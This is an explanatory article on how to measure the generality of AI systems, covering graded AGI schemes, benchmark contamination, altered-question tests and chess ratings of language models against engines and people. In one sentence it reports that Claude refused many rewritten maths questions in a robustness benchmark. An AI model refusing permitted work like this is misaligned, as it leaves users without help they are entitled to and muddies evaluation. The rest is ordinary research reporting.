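# Measuring the generality of AI systems on tasks outside their training focus

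## What does it mean to call an AI system general?

The generality of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how widely and how evenly it performs across different tasks, rather than how well it does any one of them. People want to measure it largely because of the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Generality also matters to anyone who has seen a system do one job well and wants to know whether to trust it with another. Discussions of the subject usually contrast specialised systems, which do one task or a small family of tasks, with language models, which are general-purpose systems that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems.

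We could give the same five requests to Stockfish, a chess engine that has been among the strongest in the world for years, and to a current language model such as OpenAI's Astra. The requests are to choose a move in a chess position, write a letter to a landlord, write a program that sorts photographs by date, play a board game whose rules someone invented this morning, and plan a week in Portugal.

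Stockfish can handle the chess position. It exchanges short text commands with the software that displays the board. One command sets up the position, another starts the calculation, and Stockfish sends back a move. In the 2025 source code, a line that begins with a word outside a fixed list of commands produces an "Unknown command" message. Version 19, released in September 2026, prints an error and quits when it receives an invalid position or command. Stockfish therefore cannot attempt the letter, the photo program, the new game or the holiday, even badly. The language model will attempt all five tasks with varying success, though its chess move will usually be weaker than Stockfish's.

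Skill and generality are different, and a system can have much of one and little of the other. Musser illustrates this in a September 2026 Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

### How an engine and a language model are made

Every part of a chess engine serves chess. The engine combines search with evaluation. The search plays out possible moves, the replies to them, and so on to some depth, and the evaluation scores how good the position is at the end of each line. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that human experts once wrote the scoring rules by hand, and that a small neural network now computes the score. The search method, called alpha-beta, saves work by abandoning lines that cannot change the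 choice of move. Suppose one move guarantees at least +0.5. If the engine finds a reply to a second move that holds it to +0.2, it can skip every other reply, because the second move is already worse. The Stockfish developers report that the program searches over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. They trained the network in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions scored by another strong engine's network.

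Developers build a language model in stages. They first adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a very large body of text. They then train it on examples of requests with good responses so that it follows instructions. In reinforcement training, the model attempts a problem many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the model is adjusted to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The later stages concentrate on tasks that developers care about, such as programming. The tasks that developers deliberately train a model to do well are its training focus, and they cover much less than the text used in the first stage.

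On this account, a language model also begins with a single task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, agrees but argues that predicting the next word is a special case, because doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and so a model trained on this one task becomes broadly capable.

How general a system looks also depends on how its use is described. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) imagine a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction". They settle on counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, though they admit that this is not fully rigorous. This gives the expected result for Stockfish and Astra, regardless of how either works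 internally. But it counts any request a system will accept, even if the system does the task badly.

### Breadth, evenness and learning speed

People who call a system general may have any of three properties in mind. Breadth is the number and variety of tasks the system can do to some chosen standard. Evenness is how little its performance varies from task to task. Learning speed is how quickly it learns an unfamiliar task.

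*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. A system's generality therefore depends on the target, and raising the target makes every system narrower.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind proposal, focuses on how even a system's abilities are. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. It proposes testing a system on each faculty, giving the same tests to a sample of adults, and reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms on each. It keeps the ten percentages separate, as a profile, because an average would hide a serious weakness in one faculty if the system had excellent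 scores on most of the others. A system with such a weakness would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can manage.

The oldest criterion for calling an AI system general is how fast it learns. An early definition of AGI, from a 2007 book that Burnell and colleagues quote, included the ability to learn to solve problems that the system didn't know about when it was created. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues argue that most tests miss this because they record performance at a single moment. They would instead track performance on a new task during training, or measure how much training time a system needs to reach a given score. They would also consider how much new knowledge the system needed, since someone who can already drive one vehicle has a head start on the next. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), people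 typically have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system after even a small change in its task. For example, programmers do much of the adapting for a chess engine like Stockfish.

The three properties can come apart completely. The scores below are invented, out of 100, with 50 as the pass mark.

| System | Letter | Program | Travel plan | Chess | Practice games needed to reach 50 at a new board game |
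|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 95 | 80 | 52 | 10,000 |
| B | 45 | 44 | 46 | 45 | 10,000 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 20 |

System A is broad because it passes all four tasks, but its scores spread over 46 points and it learns slowly. System B has almost perfectly even scores and passes none of the tasks. System C can only play chess, but unlike other chess programs, it picks up a new game in an afternoon. Which system is the most general depends on whether generality means breadth, evenness or speed of learning. The pass mark matters just as much, because at 40 instead of 50, system B would pass all four tasks and be as broad as system A.

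Breadth and evenness both describe what a system can do now, and it is fairly natural to group them as generality, while learning speed describes what the system could learn to do. A report of "general" performance is hard to use if it doesn't specify which of the three was measured.

### Graded schemes

In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed the best-known scale, which rates AI systems by their level of performance and by whether they are narrow or general. For every level above "Emerging", they compare the system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare its written English only with that of people fluent in English.

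| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | paid human workers behind a website |
| 1: Emerging | an unskilled person, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
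| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every person | Stockfish, AlphaFold (protein structures) | none yet |

A general system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. The language models of September 2023 were "Competent" at short essays and simple programming but "Emerging" at most other tasks, so their overall level was "Emerging". Those ratings are three years old and can't be used to judge the models of 2026.

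Morris and colleagues' scale does not specify which tasks make up "most cognitive tasks" or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, reasonably, because individual people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing AGI definitions, credits the scheme with treating generality as a separate axis but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more specification. A system's percentile also depends on the comparison group. Morris and colleagues would compare a chess-playing system with adults who play chess, whereas Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system that plays like a weak club member might beat most of the second group but few of the stronger players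 in the first.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to sorting systems into two columns, narrow and general. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone trying to forecast a system's impact needs to know how narrow or general it is. They instead grade systems by the range of tasks they can perform.

| Level | Range of tasks | Systems they place there |
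|---|---|---|
| G.0 | none | |
| G.1 | one task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | a family of related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | several domains that call on different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | the majority of human cognitive domains | |
| G.5 | all human cognitive tasks | |

The objection seems right about the table's columns. Morris and colleagues would put a fully self-driving car under "narrow" with AlphaGo, although driving involves many more kinds of problem than Go does. Their written definition, a range of tasks, allows for degrees of generality, and only the table divides it in two. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column between "Narrow" and "General".

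The replacement also has a problem, because its standard of performance drops as the levels rise. At G.1 and G.2 a system must master its tasks. From G.3 the headings still refer to mastery, but the descriptions require only that the system operate successfully or fulfil the tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 is graded G.3 for tasks like translation and advice, with no measurement of how well it did them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, gets the same grade. The five levels in Morris and colleagues grade performance and the five in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade range, so the two schemes differ more than Lassiter and Bent (2026) suggest in *Defining AI Agents*, which presents them as rival gradations of generality. Used together as two coordinates, they would describe a system more fully than either does alone. Neither measures learning speed, although Morris and colleagues do list learning new skills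 among the tasks a general system must be able to perform.

### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

When a language model loses badly to a chess engine, the result shows a specialist gap, which is how far a language model trails the best specialised system on that system's own task. It does not by itself show that the model is less general than it looked. The criticism that language models lack a breadth that people have is about a generality gap, which is how much further a system's performance falls than a person's on tasks outside what each has practised.

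Suppose a person scores 80 on tasks they have practised and 65 on tasks they have not, a fall of 15 points. A language model scores 90 on tasks within its training focus and 60 outside it, a fall of 30. The generality gap is the difference between the two falls, 15 points. Suppose also that a chess engine scores 100 at chess, the model 40 and the person 45. The specialist gap is the engine's lead over the model, 60 points. The engine's score does not affect the generality gap, and the specialist gap would still be 60 if the model's scores on other tasks fell by only 15 points, which would make the generality gap zero.

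The person in this example trails the engine by 55 points, and people are normally worse than engines at chess. The Stockfish developers describe their program as stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, and a "Superhuman" grade from Morris and colleagues means by definition that a system outperforms every human. Nobody takes a grandmaster's loss to Stockfish as evidence that the grandmaster lacks general intelligence. Stockfish has the same advantage over a language model as over a grandmaster, because it only has to play chess, was trained on hundreds of billions of positions and searches millions more every second.

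Tools further complicate the specialist gap, since a language model allowed to run Stockfish has no such gap in chess. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they concede that the score then depends partly on the software around the model. They also want the human sample to work under the same conditions, with access to the same tools, and a person allowed to consult Stockfish would close the gap just as easily.

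A chess result can still be evidence of a generality gap if unfamiliar positions weaken a model's play much more than that of people with comparable experience of chess. How badly the model or the people lose to Stockfish would not matter.

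## How can one tell that a task lies outside what a system was trained for?

Measuring a generality gap requires sorting tasks into those a system has practised and those it has not. This is easy for Stockfish, which has trained only on chess positions, but hard for a language model, mainly because developers rarely publish their training data. *Generality*, an essay from March 2025, argues that effectively no language model comes with enough information for an outsider to check whether a given benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) leaked into its training. There are a few exceptions, such as the research model Olmo 3, whose developers release the data.

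Publishing the data would solve only part of the problem. The text used in the first stage of training covers nearly everything people write about, so it is difficult to think of an everyday task that doesn't appear in it. Reinforcement training then adds practice tasks, which companies write, buy or generate and seldom describe. An outsider who tests a new model on logic puzzles usually can't tell whether it already attempted thousands of them during training.

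### Absent, rare, or never a target

Researchers often call an unfamiliar task "out of distribution", where the distribution is the range of material and tasks from which the training examples came. The phrase can mean that a task is absent from the data, like a newly invented board game, or that it is rare, like translation between two languages that few people write. It can also describe a task that is common in the data but that no developer trained the model to do well. For example, web pages contain many chess games written out move by move, so a model that learns to predict those pages gets some practice at chess, even if nobody scored its moves or trained it to win.

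A failure means different things depending on whether the task was absent from the training data or present but never a training target. A model that does badly at an absent task may be poor at handling novelty, whereas one that plays chess badly after training on many recorded games has failed to turn that data into skill. A search of the data can show that a task is absent or rare, but only the developer's list of training tasks can show that it was never a target.

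### Searching for contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. It makes a familiar task look new. Developers usually filter for it by matching text. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters, a method that catches copied questions but usually misses reworded ones.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such filters miss. They searched Olmo 3's training data for items that would teach a model to solve a test question even if they shared little of its wording. The search covered all of the later-stage data and a 1% sample of the first-stage text, about 260 gigabytes in total. One program picked out the candidates closest in meaning, and a language model then judged whether each was equivalent. The researchers found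 an equivalent for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of harder competition problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds, because one of its questions asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a textbook exercise that a large body of code would be expected to contain. More embarrassingly, Olmo 3's reinforcement training data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team reported scores. Outsiders could find the error only because the data were public, and the team has since fixed it.

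When the training data are secret, investigators have to look for traces of them in a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one such search. The benchmark consists of 500 problems from public software projects, each with a human-written fix. GPT-5 questioned three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach to draw out details it had not supplied. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

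A search like this can establish contamination but can't rule it out. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on half the questions in six benchmarks and checked whether ten detection methods could tell which half. They scored each method by how often it rated a question the model had seen as more likely to be in its training data than one it hadn't, so guessing would score 50%. One method initially averaged 89%. After a brief round of reinforcement learning, most methods did worse, although the models kept their inflated benchmark scores. When training on the benchmark questions came last, almost every method did about as well as guessing.

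Detection is no easier when the leaked questions enter during reinforcement training. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing detectors performed close to chance, and proposes a method that improves on them by up to 30%. Clean results therefore offer little reassurance, even when the developer is honest, and a dishonest developer could exploit this weakness.

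### New, private and generated tests

An alternative is to write questions that the model can't have seen. If a test appears after a model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data end, the data can't include copies of it, but they can still include something very similar. New competition problems, for example, are often variations on old ones. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that evaluators should ask whether a model was trained on material close enough in meaning to point towards the answer, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic text. Once a test is public, the next model's training data may also include the test itself.

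Keeping a benchmark's questions private slows their spread into training data, and OpenAI now recommends it. But a developer who knows what type of question to expect can still train a model on similar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded questions from half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the half it had never seen, so keeping the second half secret would not have prevented the improvement. Accuracy did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, but those may have been too hard to reveal any benefit, since Olmo 3 scored 28% on them and guessing would score about 24%.

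*Generality* gives an older example, in which scientists built a model to find tumours in medical scans. It did well on scans they had held back from training but was useless with real patients, because it had learned to detect the rulers that appeared in some of the images. The held-back scans came from the same collection, so some of them had rulers too.

Evaluators can also write a program that generates fresh questions, as the research group Epoch AI does with chess puzzles, but new questions do not make the task itself new. Chollet (2019) objects in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a generator is usually a fairly simple program, since a person had to write it. A developer who obtains the generator can produce unlimited practice material, and one who works out its rules can write a solver for every question it can produce.

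### Altered versions of familiar tasks

Evaluators can also change a familiar question and see whether the model still gets it right. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates these changes for mathematics problems. It uses GPT-5 to turn each problem into a question with blanks, a program that fills the blanks with valid values, and a program that computes the answer. "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes a question about any two people and any sensible numbers of apples. The numbers, names and wording can change, but the calculation stays the same. Human experts checked all the competition-level variants.

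The study tested 16 models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the original problems and their variants, with five attempts at each. GSM8K contains school word problems, AIME is an American mathematics competition, and Beyond-AIME is a little-used problem set that is as hard as AIME or harder.

| Problem set | Difficulty and circulation | Originals correct | Variants correct | Change in points |
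|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | easy, very widely circulated | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | hard, little circulated | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | hard, widely circulated | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | hard, widely circulated for longer | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

All 16 models did worse on the variants of both AIME sets. In one failure, a model assumed a square grid, as in the original problem, although the variant's grid was not square. The pattern fits Cheng and colleagues' explanation that the models were partly relying on familiarity with particular problems. Rewriting alone did not lower scores on the other two sets, and the drop was twice as large for the competition that had circulated longer. Even so, the models solved about 70% of the AIME 2024 variants, so familiarity accounts for only part of their success.

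Although the study tested 16 models, its evidence is limited because each AIME year has only 30 problems. The 95% interval for the 2024 drop, 11.4 to 17.0 points, reflects variation between models. It doesn't account for the chance that some variants were harder than the originals, which would lower every model's score. When two other language models wrote their own variants, the 2024 drops were similar, at 12.8 and 15.1 points. This makes it less likely that the first variants happened to be harder, though all the variants were based on the same 30 problems.

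Other studies show how results on altered questions can be misleading. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote mathematics problems in 13 ways and found that the leading closed models mostly handled the changes, while models with downloadable weights performed worse. Claude, an exception among the closed models, refused many of the rewritten questions, and refusals provide little evidence about reasoning. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced real facts in documents with invented ones and found that accuracy fell by up to 15.7%. The models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, so familiarity with the facts seems to help in some way other than letting models repeat memorized answers.

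A score that stays high after the questions are altered is also ambiguous. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) examined a benchmark in which models judge how two sentences are related. Models could still answer many questions after the words a human reader would need were removed, because the remaining words contained clues to the answer. But they also scored 93–98% on new questions without such clues, so they could draw the inferences too. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) applies similar methods to programming and acknowledges that they can't always distinguish memorisation from generalisation without the training data.

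### Skill, priors and experience

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that even a perfect check for contamination would not be enough, because a developer can produce skill at any known task with either built-in knowledge or data. For example, a programmer can work out how to solve a type of IQ puzzle and write the method as code, but then the programmer has done the thinking. Alternatively, a developer can collect so many examples that almost any new situation resembles an old one. In principle, a table that looks up the nearest stored example and repeats its response could play any video game well, given enough examples, but it would be no better prepared for a different game.

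OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. People take good chess as a sign of intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it. That inference fails for a machine that reached the same skill in a different way. *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that a measure of intelligence has to correct for what a system started with (its priors), what it was shown (its experience), and how far the test departs from both (the generalisation difficulty).

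Any correction for prior exposure to a task has to include the developer's. If an engineer studies a hundred puzzles and writes rules by hand, every puzzle is technically new to the finished program, including the hundred the engineer studied. Chollet therefore asks for tasks that neither the system nor its developer has encountered, and calls success on them developer-aware generalisation.

His formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

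Intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here ω is the value placed on a task and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, p(C) is its probability, and the sum runs over all such courses. A system that only sometimes learns the task therefore scores lower. P stands for priors, E for experience and GD for generalisation difficulty.

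These last three quantities are based on algorithmic complexity (H), the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task to level θ. Then H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given x.

- Priors are the share of S that the system supplies before training: P = [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] / H(S).
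- Experience is the useful new information in the training data. At each step it is H(S | current system) − H(S | current system, new data), and E is the sum of these amounts divided by H(S).
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of S still missing after taking the starting system together with R, the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples: GD = H(S | starting system, R) / H(S).

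Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task. The first has P = 0.1, E = 0.3 and GD = 0.6, so its ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The second has P = 0.5, E = 0.4 and GD = 0.1, so its ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. The first scores much higher because it had less relevant built-in knowledge (P), learned from less experience (E) and faced greater generalization difficulty (GD). Relevant built-in knowledge lowers the ratio in two ways, since it raises P and tends to lower GD. Irrelevant knowledge barely affects the ratio, so having read a million recipes does not meaningfully lower a language model's score in chess.

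Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that produces a given output. Nobody knows, for example, the shortest program that writes a good letter to a landlord. The calculation would also need the full training data and a decision about when training begins. Nearly everything a language model can do comes from experience if the starting system is the untrained network, but is a prior if the starting system is the released model.

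Chollet accepts that fully quantifying priors is generally impractical and recommends comparing systems whose priors are similar. He designed his own benchmark, ARC, to do this with coloured-grid puzzles that need only basic ideas such as objects and counting, and he keeps some of the puzzles private. One weakness he lists is that ARC does not measure generalisation difficulty. Another of his proposals seems easier to carry out. A referee would take a system trained on one game, give it variants that its developers had never seen, and record how much practice it needed to reach a set standard. The referee would still have to judge how different each variant was.

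### A training set with nothing hidden

In a small enough experiment, researchers can know exactly what the training data contain. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model had the same basic design as ChatGPT, but it was trained only on a million solutions that a conventional algorithm had produced for randomly chosen boards. Each solution was written as a starting board followed by a list of moves.

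The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it played exactly the moves the algorithm would have played. It can't have memorised the answers, since there are over ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from being solved, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on an already solved board, and it assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

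Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a random million will more often than not contain none. All of the model's million training games passed through a board one move from the solution, but almost certainly none started from one. Whether such an easy board was "in the training data" therefore depends on whether the task is to finish a game or to begin one. A tiny model trained on a single puzzle is weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, but it does show that the boundary of a training distribution can fall where no person would think to look.

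### Deciding in advance

People often decide whether a task was outside a large language model's training distribution only after seeing the result. They conclude that it was outside if the model fails, and that the training data contained something similar if it succeeds. The distinction then can't explain the model's performance, because any result would fit it. Counting every new combination of familiar material as inside the distribution makes this problem worse, because almost any task is such a combination.

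This is a fair objection to the habit, but I don't think it makes the distinction useless. Someone who knew how Bhatia chose the training boards could have predicted trouble with nearly solved ones before running the model. To make a comparable prediction about a large model, evaluators would need a written rule for sorting tasks into familiar and unfamiliar, based on something like publication dates or the number of close matches in a searchable body of text. They would have to apply the rule before seeing any answers, and fix the model, its tools and its time limits. They would also need familiar and unfamiliar tasks of similar difficulty, and people with known amounts of practice to attempt both. Finally, they would have to say how large a drop they expected and what result would prove them wrong.

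Cheng and colleagues suggest a test that meets some of these conditions. Evaluators would alter two sets of mathematics problems, one published after every model's training cut-off and one older. If familiarity explains the AIME results, scores should fall only on the older set. The test's main attraction is that its results could contradict them, but it would cover only familiar kinds of problem. To test unfamiliar kinds, evaluators would also have to keep the kind of task secret from developers, as Chollet proposed for his game variants.

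## How strong are language models at chess beside engines and people?

Chess is the easiest place to measure a specialist gap, because engines, people and language models all play it and their strength can be rated on a standard numerical scale. The best language models of late 2026 play roughly like good club players, well above the average person who plays online. The best engines would still beat them essentially every time. A model's measured strength depends heavily on its opponents and on the prompts, tools, memory and limits that evaluators give it.

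### What a rating means

An Elo rating is a number inferred from game results, such that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A has the rating Ra and player B has the rating Rb, A's expected score per game is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each expect half a point per game. If B leads by 400 points, the exponent is 1 and A expects 1/11 of a point per game, or about nine points in a hundred games. If B leads by 1,300 points, the exponent is 3.25 and 10^3.25 is about 1,778, so A expects about 0.0006 points per game, which is one win or two draws in nearly 1,800 games.

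The formula for predicting results from ratings only works within one pool of players. A grandmaster's rating of 2500 and an engine's rating of 3800 usually come from different pools, so the formula can't be applied to the 1,300-point difference between them. Adding 500 points to every rating in a pool would not change any prediction, so the general level of the ratings is a convention. For example, a program that picks legal moves at random has a rating of −122 in one of the tests below and 400 in another.

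An engine's rating can also differ from one list to another. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) rank engines by their games against one another. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (13th December)* gives Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 4081 at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (15th August)* gives the same version 3797 at a variant that shuffles each side's pieces separately. A proper comparison of players from two pools requires games between them or against the same opponents.

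### A random mover and a graded engine

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested over 50 language models in two stages. In the first, each model played 30 games as Black against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn, the model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It had no record of earlier moves. It lost if it made three invalid attempts in a row or went ten rounds of conversation without moving. A game that reached 100 moves was a draw.

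Anyone who knows how to force checkmate should beat this opponent, but most of the models could not beat it consistently. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, won all 30 of its games at the medium effort setting. The weaker models were rarely checkmated. Failures to follow the instructions ended 71.9% of the non-reasoning models' games and 24.4% of the reasoning models' games, so this stage tested instruction-following at least as much as chess. Kolasani and colleagues intended this, and used the stage to decide which models to test further.

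In the second stage, the better models played Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable skill. Its lowest level corresponds to a chess.com rating of about 250, and each level above that adds about 125. To rate a model, the researchers found the rating at which its expected total score, according to the rating formula, matched its actual total. They then added 35 points because the model always played Black, which is a slight disadvantage. The highest rating was 758, for o3 at low effort.

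The table compares o3's score at each level with the score the formula predicts for a player of that rating playing Black. The o3 scores come from an earlier version of the paper by Kolasani and colleagues, and each row covers 32 or 33 games.

| Engine's rating | o3's score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 82% | 94% |
| 375 | 73% | 88% |
| 500 | 76% | 78% |
| 625 | 68% | 64% |
| 750 | 72% | 46% |
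| 1375 | 3% | 2% |

A single rating describes these results poorly. The formula predicts that o3's score should fall steeply from the first row to the fifth, but o3 did nearly as well against the fifth opponent as against the second. Its rating would be about 550 if calculated only from its games against the weakest engine, and about 950 if calculated only from its games against the 750-rated engine. This may be because the researchers counted a reply that took more than ten minutes as a loss. If o3 forfeited a fixed share of its games that way, it would drop points even to opponents it could easily beat.

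The comparison with people also changed between versions of the paper. The earlier version described o3's rating of 758 as far below that of the average online player. The later version gives the average chess.com rating as 611, across about 63 million players, which puts o3 somewhat above average. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen had the top rating on the site, 2839.

### The exhibition and the Atari games of 2025

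Google launched Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where models play games against each other, in August 2025. It opened with a knockout chess tournament between eight language models, including o3, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Each match lasted up to four games, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, and o3 won the tournament. Four games give little evidence of which of two closely matched players is stronger, so Kaggle based its ranking on a much larger set of games in which every model played every other.

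In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google promised over a hundred matches for each pair of models. The first published ranking used at least 40, according to the Kaggle statement in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. The models received the game as text, with no tools and nothing to check whether their moves were legal. Chessdom gives o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4, the runner-up, 1395. o3's rating is more than 900 points higher than in *LLM CHESS*, but the opponents, the setup and possibly the reasoning effort were different, and we can't tell from the two results how much each difference mattered.

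Google wrote at the launch that engines like Stockfish would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". In a more widely shared, informal test that summer, engineer Robert Caruso had ChatGPT play Video Chess, a 1979 program for the Atari 2600 console. ChatGPT lost badly after repeatedly losing track of the pieces, and Microsoft's Copilot then lost to the same program. These games fairly showed how poorly the chatbots of mid-2025 kept track of a board over a long conversation, but developers have since replaced those models several times.

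*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by February 2026, Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the two highest ratings on the Kaggle chess leaderboard. It describes their improvement over the Gemini 2.5 generation as significant. Because the models on this leaderboard play only each other, the ratings show their relative strength, not how any of them would do against a person or an engine.

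### Ratings of the current models

*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an independent ranking, rates language models on the same scale as human players. The models play each other and a few engines with known ratings on Lichess, an online chess site. Two engines are versions of Maia, a neural network that imitates human players of a given strength. Each model receives the current board, the list of moves so far and its own earlier reasoning, but no list of legal moves. A model can retry after its first illegal move but loses the game if it makes a second.

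These are some of the ratings from November 2026. The last column converts them to the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, using survey data that cover only the stronger players.

| Player and reasoning effort | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | FIDE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 2132 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | Feb 2026 | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 2040 |
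| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sept 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 1763 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | Nov 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 1652 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | |
| Random mover | | 400 (fixed) | | 2,003 | |
| GPT-4o | Nov 2024 | −53 | −141 to 35 | 211 | |

A FIDE rating of 2132 is that of a strong club player, well short of the 2500 required of a grandmaster. Ratings around 1700 are ordinary among tournament players. The intervals are wide because few models have played many games. Games can be expensive, at about $2 each for Claude Fable 5.2 and 35 cents for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

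The top ratings may be somewhat too high. The strongest engine in the pool, Eubos, has a fixed rating of 2357 and has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other. The rating formula gives it an expected score of about 89% against opponents rated 2000, or 57 points out of 64. Eubos may have done better than that because many of its opponents were weak, or because the top models are overrated. The ranking's author also expects models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness.

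At the bottom of the table, GPT-4o has a lower rating than a program that moves at random. Only 83.5% of GPT-4o's moves were legal at the first attempt. The random program has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games, presumably largely because its opponents forfeited. GPT-6 Astra's moves were legal 99.5% of the time, so its rating depends much more on how well it plays.

Ratings have not risen steadily with each release. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that does no reasoning before it answers, has a rating of 1643 from 118 games. This is higher than the rating of any GPT-5 model in the ranking, although those models are far better at most other things. Chess skill evidently depends on details of training that have little to do with general ability. We can't tell from ratings alone whether such models work out their moves or recall them from recorded games.

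### Epoch's puzzles

A puzzle test avoids some problems of full games, since a model can't lose track of a position it sees only once. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 computer-generated positions that appear nowhere else. The program plays the first six moves of a game at random, then has Stockfish finish it at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then looks for positions with a single best move that the weakened version missed. The program discards those where the best move is an obvious capture. About one game in five yields a puzzle.

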